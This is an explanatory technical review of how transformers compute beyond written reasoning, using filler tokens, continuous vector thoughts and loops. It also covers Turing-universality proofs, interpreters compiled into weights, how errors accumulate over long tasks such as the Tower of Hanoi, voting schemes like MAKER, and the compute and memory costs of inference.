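Many later models benefit from filler without any known training for it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of 907 fairly easy competition problems. It solved 51 per cent when the numbers from 1 to 300 were placed between the problem and the answer, and showing the problem five times worked equally well. With 12,000 tokens for written reasoning it solved 90.6 per cent, so the gain from filler was about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning. GPT-4.1 did not improve significantly. On generated arithmetic problems, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53 to 32 per cent, but repeating the problem raised it to 68 per cent.

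Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on 1,000 problems per task, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations, and the multiplication problems had four-digit factors. Some of their results, in per cent correct:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
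|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic with filler, but the experimenters could not set the beginning of its response, and selection effects may have inflated the figure. GPT-5.5 solved almost everything without filler, so these tasks are too easy to measure the effect in models that strong.

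Higher accuracy does not prove that a model works on the question at the filler positions. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, and the filler still improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication. Lists of animals or fruits used as filler made Qwen3.5-397B abandon the required answer format, which cut its accuracy on multiplication from about 90 per cent to almost zero. Training Qwen3-235B to use filler, by reinforcement learning or from examples, produced no lasting advantage.

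In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) give better evidence that models compute at the dots. One of their tasks is a chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, followed by a question about the last variable. Filler raised accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 per cent for Kimi K2. They then swapped the stored keys and values at the dots between pairs of questions. This changed the answer in 35 per cent of cases, and in 6 per cent the model gave the other question's answer.

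They also looked for the intermediate results by applying the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers. Without filler, the results appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the theory well, since the dots give a single pass more room to compute, but the order of layers still limits how many successive steps it can complete.

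The evidence on smaller models is mixed. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice exams. Smaller models tended to gain more in that study, but the weaker models in Greenblatt's tests gained little.

*Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to use special "abstract" tokens, which have no dictionary meaning, as a reasoning trace. If a model chooses each token itself, the choice carries information to the next pass, so the tokens are not filler. The trace then has the same computing power as an ordinary chain of thought, although people cannot read it.

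### A vector in place of a token

In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model uses its last output vector directly as the next input, without choosing a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A vector of 768 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 12,288 bits, over 700 times as many, although rounding errors and the way the network uses the vector may make the usable amount much smaller.

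A written token also leaves keys and values in every layer, and these hold far more than 17 bits. But when a layer stores something, only that layer and the ones above it can use it at later positions. The vector carries results from the top layer back to the bottom, so every layer can work on them again.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, showed what this makes possible in searching a network of one-way roads. Each town has its own vector, at right angles to all the others, and one continuous thought holds the sum of the vectors of all the towns reached so far, scaled to length one. Suppose roads lead from A to B, from A to C and from C to D. The search then produces

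A, (A + B + C)/√3, (A + B + C + D)/2.

The transformer's first layer collects the start and end of each road at one position. In the second and last layer, the current thought matches every road whose start is in the sum, and attention adds the ends of those roads. The feed-forward network removes weak traces of other towns and makes the remaining weights equal. At the end, the model compares the sum with two candidate destinations and picks the one that the sum contains.

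The model uses about as many vectors as there are roads on the shortest route between the two towns farthest apart, counting distance in roads. If there are 1,000 towns and 5,000 roads, and no shortest route has more than ten roads, ten vectors are enough. The written search that Amiri and colleagues analysed takes on the order of 50,000 tokens, ignoring constants. Their proof that this is optimal covers only the strictest kind of hard attention, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether other transformers could use a much shorter written chain.

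The saving requires a wide network. Vectors for 1,000 towns can all be at right angles to each other only if each has at least 1,000 entries, so the width has to grow with the number of towns on the largest map the model should handle. The proof also uses exact real numbers, though the filtering step removes small errors.

To test the idea, Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch on questions that take three or four steps. Accuracy was nearly perfect with continuous thoughts and about 75 per cent with written steps or no steps. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Even a twelve-layer transformer with written steps reached only 83 per cent.

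The two versions used different amounts of computation. The extra layers favoured the written version, but its chains contained only the steps of the correct route, so the model had to pick each next step without writing down the alternatives. The vectors could hold several alternatives at once. A fairer test would let the written version record its search and give both versions the same number of layer computations.

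### What vectors lose

Training on written text is fast because every token is known in advance, so a computer can process all positions in parallel. Continuous thoughts must be computed in order because each depends on the one before, and there is no correct vector to use as a label. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained in stages, replacing one more written step with a vector at each stage, for a total of 300 passes through the data.

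Trained models may not use the extra capacity. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains mathematically how a simplified two-layer transformer can learn to keep several routes in one vector, even if each training example shows only one. But *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found signs of this only in models trained from scratch. Models first trained on ordinary text either committed to a single token or found shortcuts that did not need several candidates. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports the opposite for its own training method, which shortened reasoning chains by a factor of 2.7 to 5.5 and outperformed earlier vector-based methods. Shorter chains are useful either way, but they do not show that one vector holds many lines of reasoning.

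Readers also can't read the intermediate steps as text. Zhu and colleagues could check what their vectors held by comparing them with the known vector for each town. Interpreting hidden computation in a large model takes more work. Brauer and colleagues used a language model to pick the likely values from a list of candidates, and recovered the intermediate values from filler positions in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. Their tasks had only a few simple intermediate values, so open-ended reasoning would probably be harder to recover.

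Written tokens have another advantage because a model can pick them at random. Xu and Sato (2025) proved in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that a model that samples its tokens can estimate the number of solutions to some problems where the exact number is believed to be infeasible to compute. Continuous thoughts and loops, as the paper defines them, involve no random choices, and under standard assumptions they cannot do the same.

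### Loops and the depth of a computation

A looped transformer sends the vectors from its last layer back through the same layers. This adds sequential steps without adding weights, and the number of loops can increase with the length of the input. In theory, loops can also reproduce a written chain of thought. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) does this by letting each loop update only one new position, so each loop performs one decoding step.

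The greater advantage comes from updating many positions or values at once. Xu and Sato compare the methods on computations made of many small operations, some of which need the results of others. A written chain of thought can do one operation per token, so it needs about as many tokens as there are operations. Loops and continuous vectors can do a whole level of operations, those that don't depend on each other, in a single round. Combining 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 operations on ten levels, so it needs about 1,023 tokens or ten loops.

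The model has to be large enough to do a whole level at once. Xu and Sato allow a different, wider model for each input length, with numbers of about log n bits. They also count rounds rather than arithmetic. Ten loops over 1,024 positions run the layers 10,240 times, once per position and loop, whereas reading the input and writing 1,023 tokens runs them 2,047 times. Loops do more arithmetic here, but most of it in parallel.

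Let TC^k be the class of problems solvable by circuits like those for TC0, but with depth on the order of (log n)^k. For short chains, Xu and Sato proved that (log n)^k loops or vectors solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while the same number of written tokens solves only problems in TC^(k−1). The limit on written tokens holds because a constant-depth circuit can handle a block of log n tokens by trying every possible block in parallel, as in Li, Liu and colleagues' argument. The depth therefore depends only on the number of blocks, which is (log n)^(k−1). Loops are more powerful than the same number of written tokens if the two classes differ, which most complexity theorists believe but apparently nobody has proved.

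Merrill and Sabharwal get the same classes by combining loops with filler tokens. With about (log n)^d loops and polynomially many filler tokens, a transformer with one set of weights for all input lengths solves exactly the problems in TC^d, for d of at least 1. *Looped Transformers* (2026) summarises the result by saying that padding expands the workspace and looping adds sequential depth. One example is deciding whether a route exists in a network of one-way roads. A parallel search can double the length of the routes it has found in each round, so about log n rounds are enough. The method that Merrill and Sabharwal rely on uses on the order of n³ filler tokens. For an input of 1,000 tokens, this takes about ten loops and a billion filler tokens, ignoring constants.

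Even when the number of loops grows as a fixed power of log n, these transformers can solve only problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve every problem in P, which most complexity theorists believe is a larger class.

### Many machine steps in one token

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, October 2026) combines loops with a written chain. In the construction, the model runs one block of layers L times for each token. Each run performs one step of the kind of queue machine that Li and Wang used, and the model writes out only every L-th state.

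Each loop has its own stored keys and values, so the third loop at one position, for example, can read only what the third loop stored at earlier positions. Zhou and Lu work around this restriction by making the length of every queue one more than a multiple of L. With L = 3 and a queue of seven symbols, the symbol at the front always entered the queue six steps earlier. Six steps are exactly two tokens, so the model finds the symbol two positions back, in the same loop.

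As in Li and Wang's construction, simulating one step of a Turing machine with s tape cells takes on the order of s^(1/m) queue steps with m levels of queues. Zhou and Lu's construction divides both the number of tokens and the number of positions in view by L, which can be at most about s^(1/m). The table gives an example with a million cells, a million machine steps and two levels, ignoring constants.

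| | One loop per token | 1,000 loops per token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Positions in view | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs of the block, one after another | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Stored entries | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The sequential work and the memory stay the same, because each position now stores 1,000 sets of keys and values. A short visible chain can therefore involve a very long computation. The looped model also does no less work than the best methods that write out their steps. Yang, Srebro and colleagues' model, which erases finished work, also generates about a million tokens for such a run and needs only one pass through its network for each. However, it keeps about a million tokens in context, and its precision has to grow with the tape.

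Zhou and Lu keep the precision fixed even with softmax attention. The right position scores 256 points more than any other, and e^(−256) rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the wrong positions get no weight, however many there are. This relies on the software rounding exactly as the proof specifies.

The construction also assumes that the input is already in the stored keys and values of every loop. Zhou and Lu do not count the computation needed to put it there or prove that reading a prompt in the normal way would do so. They ran no experiments, but they suspect that such a computation would be hard to learn from text, because with 1,000 loops per token the training data would contain only one of every thousand states.

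## Tests on real language models: do they carry out long computations correctly?

Most of the proofs build a transformer whose weights are specific to one Turing machine. A deployed language model uses the same weights for every task and receives its program in the prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction covers this case in principle, since it can produce a transformer that simulates a universal Turing machine. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, built such a transformer explicitly and counted the tokens it needs.

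### One set of weights for every program

Qiu and colleagues prove that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function when given the right prompt. Each function has one finite prompt that works for all inputs, so the prompt can't just list the answers, and the transformer has too few bits to memorise infinitely many functions.

Turing machines are awkward to write into a prompt, because they can have any number of states and tapes, while the prompt's alphabet and the transformer's size are fixed. Qiu and colleagues therefore designed a simpler language. Its programs are numbered lists of instructions for two tapes of 0s and 1s. An instruction can move a head, write a bit, halt, or jump to another instruction if the head reads a particular bit. The following program adds one to a binary number, with the head starting on the last digit:

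| Number | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | if the bit is 0, go to 4 |
| 1 | write 0 |
| 2 | move left |
| 3 | if the bit is 1, go to 1 |
| 4 | write 1 |
| 5 | halt |

Given the input 011, the machine follows instructions 0, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and leaves 100 on the tape. This example is slightly simplified, because the proof uses two bits for each input digit. With only one bit, a 0 could be either a digit or an empty cell.

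The transformer reconstructs the tapes from its chain of thought, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof. A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps needs on the order of t log t tokens. The log t factor comes from fitting any number of tapes onto two. A million steps would need about 20 million tokens, ignoring constants.

The proof assumes hard attention and replaces the usual query and key matrices with small neural networks. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that any trained model has them.

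### A universal machine run by Gemini

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They took a very small universal Turing machine, published by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods in 2009, with 15 states and two tape symbols, and translated it into a queue machine with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. Each rule reads the two symbols at the front of the queue, deletes the first and appends one symbol at the back, except for 16 rules that append two, which lets the queue grow.

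Schuurmans and colleagues put the whole list of rules into a system prompt, which is text that precedes every request. Each request adds only the two symbols at the front of the queue, and the model has to reply with what the matching rule appends. After they experimented with the prompt, the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly in a test with one request per rule.

A program outside the model stores the queue, resends the system prompt with each request, moves the two-symbol window forward one place, appends the reply to the end of the queue, and stops when a halting symbol appears. Schuurmans and colleagues regard this as a natural extension of ordinary decoding, but ordinary decoding puts each new token directly after the text the model has just read, and this program may put it thousands of symbols away.

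Checking every rule gives much stronger evidence than testing a sample of problems, because each request in a computation of any length is one of the 2,027 that Schuurmans and colleagues tried. If the model always gives the same reply to the same request, the whole run must be correct.

Schuurmans and colleagues removed the deliberate randomness by always taking the most probable token and fixing the random seeds. If replies could still vary from one call to the next, a single correct reply per rule would prove much less. A model that made a mistake in 0.15 per cent of calls would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 2,027 checks, yet it would go wrong about once every 700 steps.

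The demonstration also doesn't show that Gemini can carry out a long computation within one response. The model receives at most two symbols of the queue at a time and only has to find the right entry in a table. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that, with the same kind of outer loop, even a model that predicts each token from only the previous three can simulate any Turing machine. The universality therefore comes mostly from the loop and the table of rules.

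The simulation is also extremely slow. With n symbols in the queue, moving the simulated head one cell left takes 2n calls, while moving it one cell right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. For 1,000 symbols, that is 2,000 calls to move left and almost a billion to move right.

### Training on machine traces

In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer can learn to follow a procedure on problems longer than those in its training data. They trained a 12-layer, 150-million-parameter transformer from scratch on worked examples called "Turing Programs". Each line in these examples copies the previous one with a few small changes, just as a Turing machine changes only a small part of its tape at each step.

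For 4324 + 139, the second line is 432e+13j(1,3). The letters e and j stand for the digits 4 and 9 and mark them as the pair the network is adding. The brackets hold the carry, 1, and the answer so far, 3. The next line drops the 4 and the 9 and moves to the next pair.

| Task | Lengths in training | Test length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
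| Multiplying by a one-digit number | up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplying by a three-digit number | up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a line to data by gradient descent | up to 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

The 98 per cent accuracy on adding two 100-digit numbers implies only about one wrong token in 700,000, because each addition takes roughly 15,000 tokens in this format and one wrong token usually makes the answer wrong. But accuracy on longer problems varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights, and on some tasks it fell once problems were slightly longer than those in training. The recurrent models that Malach and colleagues trained with tools extrapolated to much longer problems, though those models stored their data in a tool.

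Hou and colleagues also generated ten random Turing machines, each with five states and 15 symbols, and trained a network on each. The networks predicted the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. This part of the study tested only single steps, and they point out that errors could accumulate over a longer run and cause it to fail.

### Programs compiled into the weights

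Researchers can also calculate the weights directly from a description of the machine, without training. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues designed a looped transformer of this kind in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. It reads its instructions and data from the input. In *Loom*, Turkcan (2026) extended the idea to 22 kinds of instruction and wrote a compiler for a subset of C. Each pass through Loom's eight layers executes one instruction. The default version has 4.7 million parameters and room for 928 instructions. Programs that run on Loom's design include a Sudoku solver and a game of Snake.

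Loom stores every bit as 1 or −1. Its last layer corrects small numerical errors by moving any value within 0.1 of 1 or −1 back to exactly that number, much as Brösamle and Eckstein's construction does. Turkcan also tested the subtraction circuit, which all the instructions share, on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. Loom is a small working computer, but it is not Turing complete because its memory is a table of fixed size.

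In March 2026 the AI company Percepta announced in its *Field Notes* that it had built a computer inside a transformer that runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains that the weights implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that compilers can translate C into. The program arrives as tokens, so the same weights can run any program, as in the theorem by Qiu and colleagues. The network has seven layers and only 36 numbers per position, divided among 18 attention heads with two numbers each.

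Two numbers are enough to look up a memory cell. The key for cell j is (2j, −j²) and the query for cell i is (i, 1), so the attention score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j = i. (The article prints the key without the minus sign, which would make the largest j win.) For i = 3, the keys for cells 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. The best score always beats the next by 1, but the scores themselves grow with i². For a million cells, the network needs about 40 bits to tell them apart, half as many as the layer-norm hash.

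Each instruction takes at most five tokens. In Tzamos's printed example, a number takes four tokens, one per byte, and a fifth records the changes to the machine's state. Li, Svete and colleagues' simulation of a Word RAM uses 63 tokens for an addition with 14-bit words, partly because it writes every bit as a separate token.

Percepta's network generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. It solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes, enough time for roughly five million tokens at that speed. Tzamos argues that if the solver program is correct, the transformer executes it correctly too. This is strong evidence that transformers can carry out long computations exactly, but Percepta's network is a dedicated interpreter, not a general language model.

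In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) added compiled arithmetic circuits to two general language models, IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.2 and Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. The method widens the models' vectors and places the circuits in the new entries, so the models can still write ordinary text. Sah compared them with the same models after fine-tuning (further training) on 12,800 arithmetic examples, using 1,200 test problems with numbers of up to six digits.

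| Model | Compiled circuits | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 | 99.17% | 42.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 100% | 61.7% |

This comparison measures the gap between what a network can express and what it learns in training. The fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps, so more training might have closed much of the gap. The circuits also have a fixed depth and can't run loops. Other projects aim to build programmable machines inside general models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two, QwenPU and Qwenputer, that compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B.

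### The Tower of Hanoi

A general language model without compiled circuits has to follow a procedure using its trained weights. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each move is easy to work out, so the puzzle mainly tests whether a model can make a long series of moves without a mistake.

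Shojaee and colleagues tested several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and collected 25 attempts for each puzzle size. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks and began to fail at around eight, and its success rate then dropped to nearly zero. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt made no difference. Near the point of failure, the models also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers interpreted these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

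Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. Writing out one move takes about ten tokens, so long solutions do not fit within the token limit. This explains failures with 13 or more disks, where the list of moves alone takes more than 80,000 tokens. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before they reached the limit. He argues that they chose to stop, and cites outputs in which a model wrote that it would cut the list short to keep it from getting too long.

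Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a small number of trials. The models evidently knew the algorithm, but an ordinary computer would run the program, so the result does not show that they could have carried out the 32,767 moves themselves. Shojaee and colleagues' test more directly addresses whether a model can act as a computer, even if their conclusion about reasoning in general goes too far.

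Lawsen's objection to another of the puzzles, River Crossing, is decisive because the study counted unsolvable cases as failures. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined both puzzles, makes the same criticism.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the Hanoi results, which is that small random errors accumulate. Its version of the test has ten disks, asks only for the first c moves, and gives the model a rule that requires no planning. The rule for move n is to write n in binary and find the position of the lowest 1, counting from the right, which gives the disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy fell as c increased, along the curve expected from such errors.

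### How errors add up

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the run. The chance that t steps all succeed is

(1 − ε)^t ≈ e^(−εt).

This equals one half when ε is about 0.693/t. For it to stay above one half over a million steps, the error per step must be below about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷. The table applies the formula to the Tower of Hanoi, using Lawsen's figure of ten tokens per move.

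| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Error per move that gives a 50% chance | Chance of success with 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 2.2% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 0.27% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.068% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.017% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million | 0.000066% | practically zero |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves. If a model is equally reliable on every move, each disk therefore squares its chance of solving the puzzle. A model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would drop to 81, 66, 43, 19 and then 3 per cent with each of five extra disks. On a graph this looks like a collapse, even though the model is no less reliable on each move.

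In tests by Shojaee and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. Independent errors at a constant rate per move don't fully explain this difference, because the first mistake would then come at about the same point on average in both puzzles. Individual moves seem to have been harder in the larger puzzle, or the model may have handled it less carefully.

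Later studies also found that error rates change during a run. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes experiments by Sinha and colleagues in which Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters looked up numbers and kept a running sum. Their accuracy per step fell as the run went on. Earlier mistakes in the text also made new ones more likely, and larger models were no less prone to this. Letting the models think before each answer removed this effect.

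A tendency to repeat mistakes makes recovery harder, but it does not affect the chance of a perfect run because it begins only after the first mistake. A decline in accuracy over time reduces that chance. If the error rate rises in proportion to the number of steps taken so far, a run twice as long has four times as many expected errors.

Models can also make errors by losing their place in a computation. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* tested a counter that the model wrote down and read back at every step. Inserting blocks of extra text into the context damaged the counter far more than it damaged the processing of individual items. The machines in the proofs, by contrast, find their place by an exact lookup.

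In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint. The model carried the intermediate values through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on the ones before. The test is strict because a wrong bit anywhere would almost certainly change the fingerprint. But 196 steps is a short computation, and a model with an error rate of 0.35 per cent per call would still succeed half the time.

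*ExeWorldBench* (2026) found that models from late 2026 still did worse on longer sequences. In this benchmark, models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which each mechanical event has to trigger the next. The scores of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declined more gradually, and at 13 steps it scored about a fifth of what it did on short sequences. The models have to design the chain of events as well as get each link right, so these results do not give an error rate for following a known procedure. The Hanoi results do not give one for current models either, because the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested date from early 2025.

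Small networks trained for a single task can be very reliable. Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku network solved 92 of 100 puzzles that each take at least a million tokens. This implies an average of less than one fatal error per ten million tokens, well below the limit for a million-step computation.

### Checking, voting and repair

The formula for independent errors applies when mistakes go uncorrected. A program can instead check the work every 100 steps and have the model redo any block that contains an error. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step, a block succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, so it needs 1.1 attempts on average, and a million-step computation takes about 10 per cent more steps. Without the checks, the chance of completing a million steps without an error would be less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

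For the model to succeed half the time over a million steps with the same error rate, the check must catch at least 99.93 per cent of its mistakes. In the Tower of Hanoi, a check for illegal moves alone would miss every legal move in the wrong direction. If the model can find a way to the goal from any position, such a move only adds a few moves, and the formula no longer applies.

Voting can help when there is no independent way to check a step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. MAKER asks for each move in separate calls to a language model. It discards replies that show warning signs and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

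A short calculation shows why this works so well. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The wrong answer therefore wins with probability

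1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

If individual replies are wrong 1 per cent of the time, the results for 20 disks are as follows.

| Lead needed (k) | Chance that the vote is wrong | Chance of completing all the moves | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

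Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes errors about 99 times rarer and adds only about one model call per move. The voting has to happen at every step. At the same error rate, only about 1 in 23,000 complete attempts at a 1,000-step task would be correct, so comparing finished attempts would be nearly useless.

The calculation also assumes that the replies to each step are independent. If a model misreads a position in the same way most of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. MAKER's success shows that this did not happen at any of the million moves in this puzzle, but other tasks may contain steps that a model consistently gets wrong.

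Pai and Xian also used repeated attempts, but only for the basic arithmetic operations inside MD5. *LEAD* (2026) found that dividing the work into smaller parts was necessary for reliable long runs on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Its subtitle refers to a "no-recovery bottleneck". A call that receives only the current position cannot detect that an earlier move was wrong, so any error that gets past the vote stays in the record.

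In MAKER, a conventional program stores the state and the model performs one small step at a time, as in Schuurmans and colleagues' demonstration and Qiao and colleagues' arithmetic agent. This suits tasks that somebody can split up in advance and whose state fits into a short prompt. In *ExeWorldBench*, the models had to design the chain of events themselves. GPT-6 Astra held up best inside Codex CLI, a coding agent, and Fable 5.1 also declined more slowly inside Claude Code. These agents can run and correct their code, which may explain the difference, although the benchmark did not test this separately.

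## What the extra tokens cost in computing time, memory and money

Long chains of thought and voting both multiply the number of times a model runs. MAKER's 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, for example, would take more than four million model calls if each move needed a lead of four votes. The computing time, memory and money needed for a long computation depend on how much one decoding step uses and how that amount grows as the text gets longer.

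### Operations per token

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the arithmetic of one decoding step at about

2N + 4 · L · D · c operations,

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, D the width (the length of the vectors) and c the number of tokens in the context. The first term is one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The second is attention. In each layer, comparing a query with c keys takes about 2Dc operations, and adding up the weighted values takes another 2Dc. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their feed-forward networks for each token, so N counts only the active parameters.

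*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) also counts the smaller operations in attention, which number 11 for each earlier token in each head of each layer. In a model with a width of 8,192 and 64 heads, they add only about 2 per cent to the second term.

After an input of n tokens, the i-th generated token has a context of about n + i. Adding up T generated tokens gives

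2NT + 4LD · (nT + T²/2).

The T² term is the cost of having every new token look back at all the others. In a standard transformer, each layer has four D × D matrices for attention and two D × 4D matrices in the feed-forward network, so N is about 12LD². The two terms for a single token are then equal when

24LD² = 4LDc, or c = 6D.

At a width of 8,192, attention takes as many operations per token as the rest of the network when the context reaches about 49,000 tokens. With 80 layers, the network has about 64 billion parameters, and at that length attention and the rest each take about 129 billion operations per token. If the model starts from a short prompt, the totals for the whole chain become equal at twice that length, about 98,000 tokens. Over a chain of a million tokens, attention takes about ten times as many operations as everything else.

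### Why memory usually sets the speed

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have to load each weight from memory before using it. Nvidia's H100 GPU can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers but takes about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 GB of memory once. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 16 GB of weights at 16 bits each. To produce one token for one user, the H100 spends about 4.8 milliseconds reading weights and 0.016 milliseconds on arithmetic.

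Companies that run models therefore process requests in batches. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for one token of every request in the batch. On an H100, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when the batch has about 300 requests. Up to that point, extra requests add almost no time, as long as their texts are short. Batching makes each token cheaper but doesn't speed up any single user's chain of thought.

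Long texts weaken this saving because each request has its own key-value cache, which the chip must also read for every token. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Running 64 requests at once produced 42 times as many tokens per second as running one when responses were about 2,000 tokens long, but only 22.5 times as many when they were 32,000 tokens long.

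Mixtures of experts benefit less from small batches. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses 16 of its 896 experts in a layer for each token, or one in 56. If each request picked its experts at random, 64 requests would together need a share of

1 − (55/56)⁶⁴ ≈ 68 per cent

of the experts, by Erdil's formula. The chip would read 38 times as many expert weights as for one request, to produce 64 times as many tokens.

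Reading a prompt takes much less computing time than writing a response of the same length, because all the prompt's tokens are known in advance and the chip can process many of them each time it reads the weights. OpenAI charges five times as much for output as for input with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

### One token after another

A provider can also divide the weights among several GPUs, so that each has less to read. But the GPUs have to exchange results several times per layer, and these exchanges take longer with more GPUs. In Erdil's simplified model, Llama 3 70B reaches its highest speed, 234 tokens per second, with 26 H100s, and adding more would slow it down. At that speed, a chain of a million tokens takes at least 71 minutes. Erdil concludes that, for a model spread over many GPUs, communication delays limit speed more than memory does.

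Erdil's model also implies that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times as large would take about ten times as long per token. Depth affects this time more than width does, because the exchanges in one layer have to finish before the next layer can begin.

Speculative decoding reduces the delay. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, as it would process a prompt. The large model keeps the predicted tokens before the first one it rejects and continues from there. The standard method does not change the probabilities of the large model's output.

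vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that speculative decoding raised the speed of a single request from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. The small model guessed seven tokens at a time. On average, each pass yielded about 4.7 accepted tokens on programming and similar tasks, but only 2.6 on creative writing. The gain therefore depends on how predictable the text is. A number copied from an earlier line is easy to guess, but a token that takes substantial computation to find may not be.

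### How speed falls during a long response

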